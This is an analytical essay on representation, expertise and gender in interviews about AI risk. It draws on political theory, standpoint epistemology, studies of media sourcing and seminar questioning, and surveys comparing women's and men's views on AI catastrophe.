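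Mansbridge's argument depends on two jobs that a parliament does: deliberation, in which members discuss which policies are good and where people's interests conflict, and aggregation, in which they settle conflicts by voting. Critics had asked sarcastically whether left-handed people need their own representatives, and she took the question seriously. A right-handed politician will serve left-handers well enough in a vote if they can punish him at the next election, but when members discuss the design of surgical instruments, a left-handed member may notice a problem that nobody else would.

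One left-hander is in theory enough to raise the point, but Mansbridge argued that in practice a disadvantaged group needs more. Several members can develop an idea together, find the confidence to voice it and sit on more committees. They can also disagree with one another, which makes it clear that no one member speaks for the whole group.

She identified four circumstances in which descriptive representation is worth some cost:

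- members of the group distrust outsiders and communicate badly with them;
- the group's interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that the issues are too new for parties to have taken positions on them;
- people have long doubted that members of the group are fit to rule;
- past discrimination has made the group doubt that the government is legitimate.

Mansbridge's best example of a new issue comes from 1993, when Carol Moseley-Braun was the only Black member of the US Senate. An amendment to an unrelated bill would have renewed a design patent that featured the Confederate flag. Moseley-Braun noticed it, objected and persuaded enough senators to change their votes. She had probably never mentioned the subject in her campaign, so voters could not have chosen her for her position on it. The argument from distrust is weaker for women. Mansbridge cites a study in which Black Americans were more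 likely to contact a Black representative than a white one, and a replication in which women were no more likely to contact a woman than a man.

Anne Phillips (2000), in *Democracy and the Representation of Difference and The Politics of Presence*, found it plausible that a well-informed agricultural expert could represent farmers' interests, but much less plausible that a male expert on gender could represent women's perspectives. She argued that an outsider can investigate an interest, but a perspective belongs to people who see things from a particular position. Experience matters more when politicians use their own judgement instead of carrying out a party's programme. As Phillips (2017) later put it, it is hard to predict a politician's view on abortion from their view on nationalising banks.

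Phillips also distinguished between representing a group and including its members. With representation, women would elect or appoint people to speak for women. Phillips preferred inclusion, in which more women would hold ordinary seats, with no duty to speak for women and no guarantee that they would. Inclusion suits interviews better, because an editor can include more women among the experts on AI risk without asking any of them for the women's view.

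In *Contingent Yes Revisited*, Mansbridge (2023) still holds that the effort worth spending on descriptive representation varies with need. In *The politics of presence revisited*, Phillips (2023) accepts that such representation has contingent value but insists that it remains necessary.

Two of Mansbridge's circumstances apply to AI. Many of the issues are new, and the lists of founders may have led people to doubt that women are authorities on the subject. Interviewing women about AI risk could reduce that doubt even if they gave the same answers as men. This would probably work best if the interviewer treated them simply as experts.

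A parliament decides what to do, so its members' interests legitimately affect the result. If a fifth of the population wants something, those people should have about a fifth of the votes. But a forecast of whether people will keep control of AI does not become more accurate just because the forecasters match the population.

### How people check expert opinion

An expert opinion is a judgement on a question within the expert's field, which may be narrow. Someone who trains language models has expert knowledge of how they learn, but not necessarily of how governments would respond to a dangerous one. AI risk involves both subjects, so hardly anyone is an expert on all of it.

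*Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, lists five kinds of evidence for people who lack the knowledge to judge an expert directly: the arguments that rival experts give, how many other experts agree, the expert's qualifications, any interests or biases, and the expert's track record. Agreement counts for less when the other experts have copied the first. A financial interest is relevant whether the researcher owns shares in an AI company or raises money by warning about one.

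Forecasters can measure a record with the Brier score:

(probability forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it an 80 per cent chance scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, and one who gave it 30 per cent scores 0.49. One forecast shows little about a forecaster's skill, since anyone can be lucky, but an average over a hundred is informative.

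Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction this way, because no one would survive to check it if extinction happened. If extinction has not happened by 2030, a forecast of 5 per cent by 2100 could still be reasonable. Listeners have to rely on the expert's reasons, answers to objections, and shorter-term forecasts, such as what AI systems will be able to do next year. Gender is not on Goldman's list, and adding it would require evidence that it predicts accuracy once the other five are known.

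### The argument for asking women as women

The argument for such an addition has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Women's experience differs from men's.
2. The difference bears on judging AI risk.
3. Women's answers therefore add information that men's answers lack.

The first premise is true on average. For example, women are far more often the targets of fake sexual images, which AI has made easy to produce. But whether the subject is discrimination or extinction, the average is a weaker guide to any particular woman researcher, whose working life may be more like a male colleague's than like most women's.

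The second premise is much stronger for discrimination and similar harms. A woman who has found a fake sexual image of herself online knows what it did to her job and friendships, and how the website responded when she complained. A company that wants to prevent such harm should ask her. Experience is less useful when the harm comes from a hiring program. A woman it rejects usually cannot tell whether it would have accepted a man with the same record. Her experience can give her a reason to suspect the program, but checking whether she is right requires an audit using data on many applicants.

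Nobody has experienced human extinction, so it is hard to say what experience would help in judging the risk of it. Much of the question is technical, such as whether a training method can give a system goals that its makers did not intend, and whether they would notice, and being a woman does not help with that. There is a better case that it helps with the parts about organisations, because keeping control of AI depends partly on whether companies act on warnings. People who have reported harassment and watched an employer suppress the complaint know something about how companies treat inconvenient warnings. But men who have reported fraud or unsafe equipment know this too, and many women have never had to make such a complaint.

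How much risk to accept is a question of values. Two researchers may agree that the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent, while one thinks the benefits are worth it and the other thinks no company has the right to take that chance. Everyone who would bear the risk has a claim to be heard, and half of those people are women. This is a good reason to include women in public decisions about AI, though a single researcher in an interview cannot speak for all of them.

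The conclusion needs something more, because even relevant experience adds nothing if listeners already know what it teaches. A little statistics gives the best case for it. Suppose two researchers estimate how many years it will take to build some AI system, and their errors have the same variance, σ². If ρ is the correlation between the errors, then:

variance of their average = σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

If the correlation ρ between two researchers' errors is 0.8, averaging their estimates reduces the variance by only 10 per cent, compared with 40 per cent if ρ is 0.2. A second opinion is therefore most useful from somebody who makes different mistakes. But a woman who trained in the same laboratory as the first researcher may share most of his assumptions, while a man who has spent his career in nuclear safety may not. An editor who wants estimates with independent errors should consider where people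 trained and how they reached their estimates before considering their gender.

### Standpoint theory

The most serious defence of the second premise comes from standpoint theory, the view that social position can give people knowledge or questions that others tend to miss. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, based her argument on a weakness in ordinary scientific method. When several teams repeat an experiment, they can detect a bias that only one team has, because the results will differ, but they will not notice a bias they all share. Harding concluded that scientists should start their research from the lives of people whom the dominant group ignores, which she considered a stricter form of objectivity than the usual one.

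Harding argued that marginalised lives supply "the scientific problems and the research agendas—not the solutions", and that the answers may lie elsewhere, for example in the conduct of powerful people. This is a narrower claim than that women know better, which is how people often read it. Men can use the method too. Harding noted that Hegel argued that the relation between master and slave was easier to understand from the slave's side, although he was not a slave himself.

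Archaeology is a good test because the field changed quickly. In *Why Standpoint Matters*, Wylie (2003) describes the wave of research on gender that began in the late 1980s. Women did most of it, and they belonged to the first generations of archaeologists that were more than 20 per cent women. They challenged assumptions about women's and men's roles in almost every active area of the field. Yet nearly half the people at the first conference on the archaeology of gender, in 1989, disavowed any connection with feminism, so a shared political outlook can't fully explain the research. Wylie thinks the women's presence in a masculine profession made its assumptions about gender easier to notice.

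She distinguished a social location, which people have, from a standpoint, which they achieve by thinking critically about how their location affects what they know. Neither automatically makes anyone right. Colleagues still have to judge a claim by how well it fits the evidence, whether it is consistent and how much it explains. People in a disadvantaged position may also lack the training or information to explain what is happening to them. Workers in a Mexican border factory, for instance, may know exactly how managers get more work out of them without knowing why the company moved the factory there.

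In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), the psychologist Steven Pinker in effect applied standpoint theory to extinction risk. He suggested that people who fear a machine takeover are projecting the psychology of dominant males onto intelligence, and thought it telling that they did not expect AI to develop "along female lines". A mostly male field could miss a shared assumption like this, though in this case a man pointed it out. But the usual argument for the danger is that a system pursuing almost any goal may do better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off, which does not assume that machines want to dominate anyone. Researchers can test whether actual systems behave this way, and the result does not depend on who first raised the question.

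The standard objection to standpoint theory is that it is essentialist, meaning it assumes all women share some nature or outlook. Mansbridge considered essentialism the greatest drawback of descriptive representation as well. Insisting that only women can represent women implies that women cannot represent men, and that any woman can represent other women. Similarly, if women had special insight into extinction because they were women, men would presumably have a special insight of their own, and there would be no way to choose between the two.

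Women also differ in ways that affect the issues they are supposed to share. Mansbridge described an Illinois commission whose sexual assault bill required a man accused of rape to show that the woman had consented. Only one of the commission's 16 members was a Black woman. Many Black women had reason to hesitate over such a law because of the history of lynching and police racism. Mansbridge could not tell whether the commission had seriously discussed this.

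These objections refute the idea that one woman can answer for all women, but Harding and Wylie never held it. Harding wrote that there is no typical woman's life, and Wylie doubted that any standpoint theorist had ever claimed automatic superiority for women. Phillips adds that if researchers refuse to use categories such as "women" at all, they cannot detect discrimination against women. In *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, Wylie defends a more modest theory, which survives the objections, that the difference social position makes to knowledge is contingent and specific to the problem. So anyone who claims that social position helps in judging extinction risk has to say which part of the problem it helps with.

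### Disbelieving women, and deferring to them

A listener can also fail to learn from a woman because he does not believe her. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker used the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. In one of her examples, from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has killed her partner, but the dead man's father dismisses her, saying, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts."

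This gives a reason to seek out women's judgements on any kind of AI risk, including extinction. If companies or journalists have ignored women's warnings, some of those warnings may contain evidence that nobody has yet considered. The remedy is to correct the prejudice without giving women's warnings extra weight. Suppose a hearer would be 60 per cent confident in a man's warning but only 40 per cent confident in the same warning, with the same reasons, from an equally qualified woman. He should raise his confidence in hers to 60 per cent, but it would be a mistake to raise it any higher because she is a woman.

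In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, Olúfémi Táíwò describes how well-meaning people make that mistake. A freelance journalist offered to hand a story over to him because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he was also a professor and the son of skilled immigrants, and he had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood the story was about. He remarks that if he had, the two of them would probably never have been on the phone. The advantages that brought him into the conversation also made him unlike the people he was supposed to speak for.

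Women who lead AI research have passed through the same kind of selection as the men who do. A professor at a famous university may know no more than her male colleagues about the women who label training data for a few dollars an hour or have a job application rejected by software. Someone who wants to learn about those women would do better to ask them.

Táíwò recommends building institutions in which affected people and specialists work together, and his example is Flint, Michigan. After the city changed its water source in 2014, residents reported that their tap water was discoloured and smelled alarming, while officials insisted it was safe. The residents had good reason to doubt the officials, but measuring the lead required laboratory tests. They collected samples, and scientists tested them and showed that the official report was wrong. The same division of work would suit many of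 the harms that AI does to women, but no group has firsthand experience of extinction to report.

### Hong and Page's diversity theorem

People who want more diverse groups of experts sometimes appeal to mathematics. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page presented a theorem that they summarised as "diversity trumps ability". In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson set out the theorem's assumptions and argued that it establishes very little.

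The theorem concerns a finite set of possible solutions to a problem. A function V gives the value of each, and one solution is the best. A "problem-solver" is a rule, φ, that starts from any solution x and returns a solution φ(x), subject to two conditions:

V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x) and φ(φ(x)) = φ(x)

Hong and Page assume that a problem-solver never makes a solution worse, and that using the same one twice achieves no more than using it once. They also assume that every problem-solver sometimes gets stuck before reaching the best solution, that for every solution except the best, at least one of them can find a better one, and that one problem-solver is better on average than all the others. Thompson showed that the theorem also requires every solution to have a different value.

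A small example has four solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two problem-solvers, A and B.

| Starting value | A reaches | B reaches | A and B together reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3.5 | 2.75 | 4 |

A is better than B, but two copies of A still average 3.5 because both get stuck at 3. A and B together always reach 4. For example, starting from 1, A moves to 3 and B moves from there to 4.

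The full theorem compares problem-solvers drawn at random with the best ones from a much larger draw. Thompson illustrated it with six problem-solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six, so the random group always finds the best solution. Ten thousand throws will almost certainly include at least fifty copies of the best problem-solver, so the "best fifty" are identical and get stuck in the same places. She concluded that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. It also requires exact copies, which employers cannot hire, and ten people probably would not all repeat the same work as ten copies of an algorithm would.

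Hong and Page had also run a simulation with 6,840 search rules, in which ten rules picked at random beat the ten best. Thompson reproduced the result but disputed the explanation. If differences among the rules caused the success, the groups with the greatest possible differences should have done even better, but in her tests they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She attributed the success to randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve algorithms. A reply, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, rejected her mathematical criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant but valued her point about randomness.

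Neither side's argument is about women. The problem-solvers in the theorem have no gender, and they are "diverse" only because they get stuck in different places. To apply the theorem to women, somebody would have to show that women and men with the same training get stuck on different problems. The theorem is also hard to apply to AI risk, because its problem-solvers share the function V and so can all recognise a better solution when one of them finds it. Two experts who put the chance of extinction at 1 and 20 per cent have no such function for judging which estimate is better.

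### Three questions for an interview

Suppose an interviewer asks a woman who works on neural networks why so few women are credited with founding deep learning. This question is purely about representation. A good answer would mention how few women earned doctorates in the 1970s and 1980s, and would compare the credit that women and men received for similar work. She might add her own experience, which is evidence about one career and may suggest what to look for in others. A man could also answer the question, and if he has led a laboratory or sat on a prize committee, he may know more than she does about why a woman was not hired or nominated. An interviewer could reasonably ask him which women he has put forward.

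The interviewer then asks, "How likely is it that people will permanently lose control of AI by 2050, and what would change your mind?" This question is only about risk. A good answer would define losing control, give a probability or a range, and explain how it could happen. It would also say which parts the researcher knows from her own work and which she has taken from others, and name evidence that would raise or lower her estimate. For example, she might say 5 per cent, rising to 10 if systems learned to hide their abilities during safety tests. The interviewer should ask a man the question in exactly the same words. Adding "as a woman" would be tokenism, because it would treat her as a symbol of women in general, and few interviewers would ask a male researcher for his estimate "as a man".

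Both subjects bear on a third question, which is whether the make-up of the field affects which risks it studies. Answering it well requires evidence that the people in a field influence its choice of topics, and there is some from medicine. In *Who Do We Invent For?* (2021), Rembrand Koning, Sampsa Samila and John-Paul Ferguson examined 441,504 medical patents filed between 1976 and 2010, and found that all-women teams were 35 per cent more likely than all-men teams to work on women's health. This supports Harding's claim about research agendas, although women who wanted to work on women's health may have chosen their fields for that reason.

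For AI, a researcher could compare the topics that women and men choose within the same subfield and at the same career stage, and check whether those topics change after more women join. Funding would complicate the comparison, because people tend to study what someone will pay for. A careful answer would also separate the choice of topic from the size of the risk. If a mostly male field had neglected discrimination, that would be a reason to study it more, but it would not make extinction less likely. Men can answer this question as well as women can, and both could start by explaining how they chose their own subject.

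## What women experts are asked: studies of news coverage and interviews

Reporters choose men as experts about three times as often as women. Researchers have counted these choices for thirty years but have paid much less attention to the questions reporters then ask. The best studies of questioning come from business and economics, not from AI.

### Women quoted as experts

The largest count is the Global Media Monitoring Project, in which volunteers around the world record who appears in one day's news every five years. For the latest round, Macharia, Dueñas Guzmán and Molina (2025), in *Who Makes the News?*, analysed 30,049 stories published or broadcast in 94 countries on 6 May 2025. Women's share of the people in these stories varied greatly by role.

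| Role in the story | Women in newspapers, television and radio | Women on news websites |
|---|---|---|
| Giving popular opinion | 45% | 40% |
| Describing personal experience | 42% | 39% |
| Eyewitness | 35% | 34% |
| Spokesperson | 23% | 25% |
| Expert | 23% | 28% |

Reporters therefore consult women and men in fairly close to equal numbers for personal experience, but not for expertise. In the traditional media, women's share of experts rose from 17 per cent in 2005 to 24 per cent in 2020 and then stopped rising. The 2025 count covered a single day, the eve of the conclave that elected Pope Leo XIV, which may have lowered women's share because stories about cardinals contain few women.

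Two studies of Spanish newspapers have counted sources in stories about AI. One of them, *¿Quién puede hablar sobre inteligencia artificial?* (Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández, 2026), covered every article on the websites of *El País* and *El Mundo* between January and June 2025 with "artificial intelligence" or its Spanish abbreviation in the headline. The 311 articles quoted 529 people, of whom 26.8 per cent were women. That is close to several estimates of women's share of AI researchers, so it is weak evidence that reporters pass over available women. But the sources also included executives and politicians, and women's share of those groups is different.

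*Mujeres que hablan sobre Inteligencia Artificial en la prensa digital española (2017-2021)* (Sainz de Baranda Andújar, Gai and Franco, 2026) examined 4,132 sources in 2,548 articles from four Spanish newspapers and found that 23.6 per cent of the sources were women. Reporters turned to women more often for stories on equality, education and culture, and to men for robotics, economics, politics and software development. Differences in specialty could explain this pattern, since a reporter writing about biased algorithms will look for people who study bias, and more of them may be women. Ruling that out would require comparing women and men with the same specialty.

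Sainz de Baranda Andújar and colleagues also found that the reporter's gender correlated with the gender of the sources. In the traditional media, Macharia and colleagues found that women made up 29 per cent of the people in stories by women and 24 per cent in stories by men. In the 2025 Spanish sample, men signed 58.5 per cent of the articles about AI and women 15.1 per cent. Newspapers can quickly change how often they quote women. In Australian science news, women made up 45 per cent of the people quoted in 2018–22, compared with 20 per cent in earlier studies, according to the Australian National University's *New research shows men still outnumber women as experts in science news* (2026).

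*Four biases that leave under-represented groups out of GenAI-assisted journalism* cites a more dramatic figure from the consultancy AKAS, which analysed 5 million online articles. In 2023, English-language media quoted five men in AI eight times as often as all 42 women on *Time* magazine's list of influential people in the field. The comparison mostly measures fame, because it sets the most famous men against every woman on a list, and the five men included Elon Musk, whom reporters quote on many other subjects.

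### Portrayals of women scientists, and tokenism

Reporters often describe women scientists differently from men. In *Spotlighting Women Scientists in the Press* (2000), Orly Shachar studied profiles in the *New York Times* and argued that they presented women as exceptions in a masculine profession and gave a good deal of attention to their domestic lives. Mwenya Chimba and Jenny Kitzinger compared profiles of women and men in British newspapers in *Bimbo or Boffin?* (2010). Half the profiles of women mentioned clothing, physique or hair, compared with 21 per cent of the profiles of men. Neither study shows what the reporters asked, because a writer can describe a scientist's appearance without asking about it and can leave out most of what the scientist said.

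Shachar called this treatment tokenism, a term that owes its usual meaning to the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter. In 1977 Kanter published a study of a large American industrial company, where a few women had recently joined a sales force of more than 300. She called a group "skewed" when one type of person made up no more than about 15 per cent of it, and called the members of that small minority tokens. She described three effects:

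- Tokens are highly visible, so they work under extra pressure, and colleagues may notice their sex more than their achievements.
- The majority exaggerates its differences from them and becomes more conscious of what its own members share.
- People fit tokens into existing stereotypes, which limits the parts they can play.

When the only woman on a panel about AI has to say what women think, she is in the position Kanter described. Kanter thought the effects came from numbers alone and would apply to any small minority. Christine Williams's study of men in nursing and other mostly female professions, *The Glass Escalator* (1992), counts against that, because the men stood out but often benefited from it. Kanter's 15 per cent threshold is also only a rough guide to AI. Women have recently earned more than 15 per cent of doctorates in AI and computer science, but they hold 13 per cent of top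 AI executive posts.

### The Finkbeiner test

In 2013 the science writer Ann Finkbeiner decided to profile an astronomer without making anything of the fact that she was a woman. Another science writer, Christie Aschwanden, turned the idea into a checklist that March. The physicist Orzel (2013), in *Asking Questions and the Finkbeiner Test*, lists the seven things that a profile must leave out to pass:

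- that the scientist is a woman
- her husband's job
- her childcare arrangements
- how she nurtures the people who work for her
- how the competitiveness of her field surprised her
- what a role model she is for other women
- that she was the first woman to do something

Aschwanden complained that campaigns to celebrate women in science had produced a formula. According to *The Finkbeiner Test* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2013), journalists do not help women by treating each one as "an archetype of perseverance". Finkbeiner defends the test in *Arguing with the Finkbeiner Test* (The Last Word on Nothing), writing that these details are meant as compliments but leave readers suspecting that the woman is "a little second-tier". The details also take up space, so a paragraph about childcare replaces one about astronomy.

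Some of the test's critics would rather include family details in profiles of men too. Physics World's *The Finkbeiner test* cites a complaint from a reader, Liz Parvin, that a profile of a male scientist did not mention whether he had children or how he combined them with his career. Orzel thought it would be better to add questions about childcare to profiles of men than to remove them from profiles of women. Finkbeiner disagreed and would leave such details out of both.

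A more serious objection is that the test hides real barriers. The Wire, an Indian news site, discussed profiles from The Life of Science, a project whose founders want government action to keep more women in research. These profiles often fail the test because they begin with the scientist's position as a woman, but they can put pressure on officials responsible for policy and facilities. The makers of the podcast *Lost Women of Science* admit in Scientific American's *The Feminist Test We Keep Failing* that they regularly break its rules. This is hard to avoid in history, because nobody could explain why reporters ignored ENIAC's operators in 1946 without mentioning that they were women.

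The objection is weaker for a living researcher whose current work is the news. A newspaper can report on barriers in a separate article, using figures for hiring and authorship, instead of raising them in every profile of a woman. The test becomes harmful only if an editor applies it to the whole newspaper and no article covers those barriers.

### Investors' questions to founders

Researchers have rarely compared the questions that women and men receive in the same setting. Kanze, Huang and colleagues (2018) did so in *We Ask Men to Win and Women Not to Lose*. They transcribed every question-and-answer session from the New York rounds of a startup competition between 2010 and 2016. Each founder pitched for six minutes and then answered investors' questions for another six. The sessions covered 189 startups and 1,857 questions, but only 23 of the founders were women.

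Kanze and colleagues divided the questions into two kinds. "Promotion" questions are about gains, such as how a founder will attract customers, and "prevention" questions are about avoiding losses, such as how the founder will keep existing customers. A program counted words associated with each kind. Because word counts can misclassify questions (a customer's "pain" may be a business opportunity), two people also coded the questions without knowing the gender of the founder or the investor. They agreed 97 per cent of the time.

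Both methods showed that investors asked men more about gains and women more about losses. Each woman received about two more questions about losses, called prevention questions, than each man did, and the average session had 3.3 of them. Women investors showed this pattern as much as men did. The women's pitches were not more cautious than the men's, so the pitches do not explain the difference in questions.

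Startups that were asked mostly promotion questions raised an average of $16.8 million over their lifetimes, compared with $2.3 million for the rest. This does not show that the questions caused the difference. Investors may have asked about losses because a business looked weak, although Kanze and colleagues adjusted for a rating of each startup's quality. In one of their analyses, the number of prevention questions accounted for the whole funding gap between women and men, but in another, women still raised less after the researchers adjusted for which type of question predominated.

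An experiment gives better evidence that the wording of questions and answers affects funding. Kanze and colleagues played recorded interviews to 194 experienced investors and 106 members of the public, who divided an imaginary $400,000 among four startups. The recordings varied only in the type of question, the type of answer and the founder's voice. The experienced investors gave about twice as much to startups whose founders had received promotion questions. When the question was about losses, founders who talked about gains in their answers got $81,113 on average, and those who talked about losses got $52,369. The separate claim that investors ask women different questions rests on data from 23 women.

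### Questions in economics seminars

Economists often interrupt one another, so their seminars are a good place to study questions. In *Gender and the Dynamics of Economics Seminars* (Dupas, Modestino and colleagues, 2022), 77 volunteers, most of them graduate students, recorded every exchange at 460 talks at 32 universities in early 2019. They noted who spoke, for how long, what kind of question it was and, when they thought it worth recording, its tone. A tone counted as "patronizing", for example, if it seemed helpful but betrayed a sense of superiority.

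Women received 3.8 more questions per talk than men, or 12 per cent more. The difference fell to 2.4 after adjusting for the seminar series, the speaker's field and university, and the person doing the coding. About half of these extra questions were requests for clarification. Women did not receive more criticism, but they did receive more patronizing and hostile questions. Counting all negative tones together, they received about one extra negative question every two talks.

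At ordinary seminars, almost all the extra questions came from women in the audience, which could be a sign of interest. At job talks, where a department is deciding whom to hire, three quarters of them came from men. The talks were public, so the coders knew each speaker's gender, and most of the coders were women. In 84 seminars with two coders, their counts of questions agreed closely (a correlation of 0.92), and men and women coders found similar gaps. These checks are more reassuring about the number of questions than about their tone, which is a matter of judgement.

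*Gender Differences in Economics Seminars* (Dupas, Handlan and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the study, covers thousands of talks and adds software analysis of recordings. It confirms that audiences interrupt women more than men within the same seminar series, and that women face more interruptions that are negative or cut them off mid-sentence.

Other results are less consistent. Marginal Revolution's *Gender and tone in recorded economics presentations* (2023) describes a paper by Amy Handlan and a co-author that analysed recordings from a major conference in 2022. Women and men received similar numbers of questions and interruptions, though the interruptions of women were slightly longer. *Seminar dynamics, perceptions and gender at the EUI Economics Department* (European University Institute, 2026), by Yusuf Agus and Christina Sarah Hauser, reports that observers at 72 seminars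 in Florence found no significant gender difference in the number of questions and almost none in their tone. A typical seminar had about 19 questions, so a 10 per cent gap would be only about two questions, which a sample of 72 seminars could miss.

The observers in Florence rated 2.4 per cent of questions as negative. Yet 80 per cent of the junior women who answered a survey, and 33 per cent of the men, believed that women speakers were more likely to get patronizing questions. Both women's and men's impressions of whether interviewers treat women researchers differently are therefore worth checking against recordings.

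### Interviews about AI

No study seems to have measured which questions women AI researchers are asked, or whether men are asked different ones. The Spanish studies come closest, but they recorded the subjects of articles, not the questions asked.

The results from startups and seminars apply only partly to interviews. Investors and hiring committees are deciding whether to give somebody money or a job, so they have a reason to probe for weaknesses. A journalist usually wants a clear explanation and a good quotation. An economist at a seminar also competes with forty other people to speak, while an interviewer questions the researcher alone. The effects could therefore be much larger or smaller in interviews, or there may be none.

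Kanze and colleagues found that 160 of the 189 founders gave answers that mostly matched the type of question they received, talking about losses when investors asked about losses. If the same happens in press interviews, and interviewers tend to ask men what AI could achieve and women what could go wrong, the women would sound more worried in print even if both groups held the same views. Because of this possible framing effect, a change in answers caused by how a question is worded, published interviews are poor evidence that women and men in AI judge its risks differently, unless the interviewers asked everyone the same thing.

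A study of podcasts would be an inexpensive way to test whether interviewers ask women and men different questions, since many researchers appear on podcasts and the recordings preserve the questions. Someone could transcribe interviews with women and men of similar seniority in the same subfield, remove names and pronouns, and have coders sort the questions into technical work, benefits, risks, representation and private life. If 40 per cent of the interviews with women and 10 per cent of those with men included a question about representation, about 32 interviews with each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Smaller differences would need many more interviews.

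### The cost of asking, and of not asking

Questions about representation take time from a researcher's other work. Consider a hypothetical field of 100 people, 20 of them women, that receives 40 requests a year to discuss why it has so few women. If every request goes to a woman, each woman handles an average of two a year. If the requests were spread evenly across the field, each person would handle two every five years. In practice, most would go to a few well-known women, whose research time is likely to be in greatest demand.

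If a woman spends ten minutes of a half-hour interview on gender, the audience also hears a third less from her about AI than from a man who spends the full half hour on it. Over many interviews, this could strengthen the impression that men are the authorities on technical questions.

But if reporters stopped asking women about unequal treatment, some mistreatment would never come to light. A woman whose laboratory left her name off a paper may be the only person willing to mention it, and payroll records can show a pattern across thousands of people but not what happened to any one of them. Most journalists do not raise the subject unprompted. Macharia and colleagues found that only 8 per cent of stories, both in traditional media and on websites, drew attention to inequality between women and men.

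Questions about being a woman in AI are a heavy burden mainly because reporters ask the same few women. Reporters can reduce that burden and still cover the subject by taking general questions to anyone who knows the figures, and by asking a particular woman about her own experience when she has said she is willing to discuss it.

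## What AI researchers say about risk in surveys, by gender

Surveys are a better way than interviews to find out whether women and men in AI judge its risks differently, because everyone answers the same question, which seldom happens in interviews. Four surveys of researchers include some comparison by gender. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) covers people in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) covers authors from leading AI conferences and was conducted for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey run from University College London (UCL). The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial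 Intelligence* (2025) compares specialists with the general public.

| Survey | Year of answers | People | Subject of the comparison | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 2022 | 327 | A catastrophe as bad as nuclear war is plausible | 46% | about 32% |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2,778 | Chance of extremely good or bad outcomes | less extreme | more extreme |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 2024 | 4,260 | Bias is the main worry | 8% | 4% |
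| Pew | 2024 | 1,013 | AI will have a positive impact on the US | 36% | 63% |

The rows can't be averaged because their subjects differ too much. Only Grace and colleagues asked for the probability of human extinction, and their published tables do not break down the answers by gender.

### Whether a catastrophe is plausible

Michael and colleagues set out to survey active NLP researchers, defined as people with at least two papers in the field's main conferences and journals in the previous three years. They counted 6,323 such people. In May and June 2022 they advertised the survey by email, on Twitter and at a conference, and promised $10 to charity for each reply. The 327 researchers who met the definition and completed the survey were about 5 per cent of the total. The response rate is unknown because nobody knows how many people saw the advertisements. Of the 327, 67 per cent were men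 and 25 per cent women, roughly the same balance as at the field's main conference in 2017.

One statement was that it is "plausible" that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Among those who took a side, 36 per cent of all respondents and 46 per cent of the women agreed. The paper's text gives no figure for men, but arithmetic supplies one. Women were about 27 per cent of the respondents who gave their gender as woman or man, so if m is the percentage of men who agreed:

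0.27 × 46 + 0.73 × m = 36

This gives m = 32 and a gap of about 14 points. The figure is approximate because the calculation leaves out respondents who were neither women nor men or did not state their gender.

The gap is also uncertain because only about 80 women took part. With groups this size, chance could make the measured gap about 12 points too large or too small, so the true gap could be anywhere from 1 or 2 points to 26. Michael and colleagues counted the gap as statistically significant, but by this estimate it barely is. They also asked about 32 statements, and even if women and men had agreed on all of them, one or two of the comparisons would probably have passed the usual test for significance by chance.

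Women and men did disagree about a good deal else, however, and mostly by more.

| Statement | Women who agreed | Men who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| The carbon footprint of large models should be a major concern | 78% | 51% |
| Some language problems will need explicit linguistic structure | 65% | 42% |
| It is unethical to release a system that is easy to use for harm | 74% | 53% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 37% | 58% |
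| Anonymous review justifies limits on circulating papers | 77% | 58% |

The fourth row makes the result on catastrophe harder to interpret. Respondents who believed that a text-only model could understand language also tended to see recent work as a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Women were less likely than men to hold the first belief but more likely to find a catastrophe plausible, so many of the women who agreed may have had something other than a superintelligent machine in mind. The statement would cover both a crude program that misreads radar signals and starts a nuclear war and a system that escapes human control. Only the second is the kind of existential risk that Hinton and others warn about, and even a nuclear war need not end humanity.

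Michael and colleagues suggested that women's answers might reflect the disproportionate harm that technology already does to some groups. They offered the same explanation for respondents who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority in NLP, 53 per cent of whom agreed with the survey's statement. This is a reasonable guess, but respondents were not asked for their reasons. The two groups may also overlap, since respondents decided for themselves whether they belonged to such a minority.

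Gender is a poor guide to an individual researcher's view. Most of the women, 54 per cent, disagreed that a catastrophe was plausible. A woman and a man picked at random from the survey would give the same answer about half the time. In 31 per cent of such pairs only the woman would agree with the statement, and in 17 per cent only the man would.

Michael and colleagues similarly found more variation within groups than between them across all their demographic groups and questions. No correlation between a group and an answer was stronger than 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation between being a woman and expecting a catastrophe was not among the ten strongest, so it was no stronger than 0.19. This means that less than 4 per cent of the variation in answers about catastrophe (the square of 0.19) is associated with gender.

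### Reweighting to equal numbers of women and men

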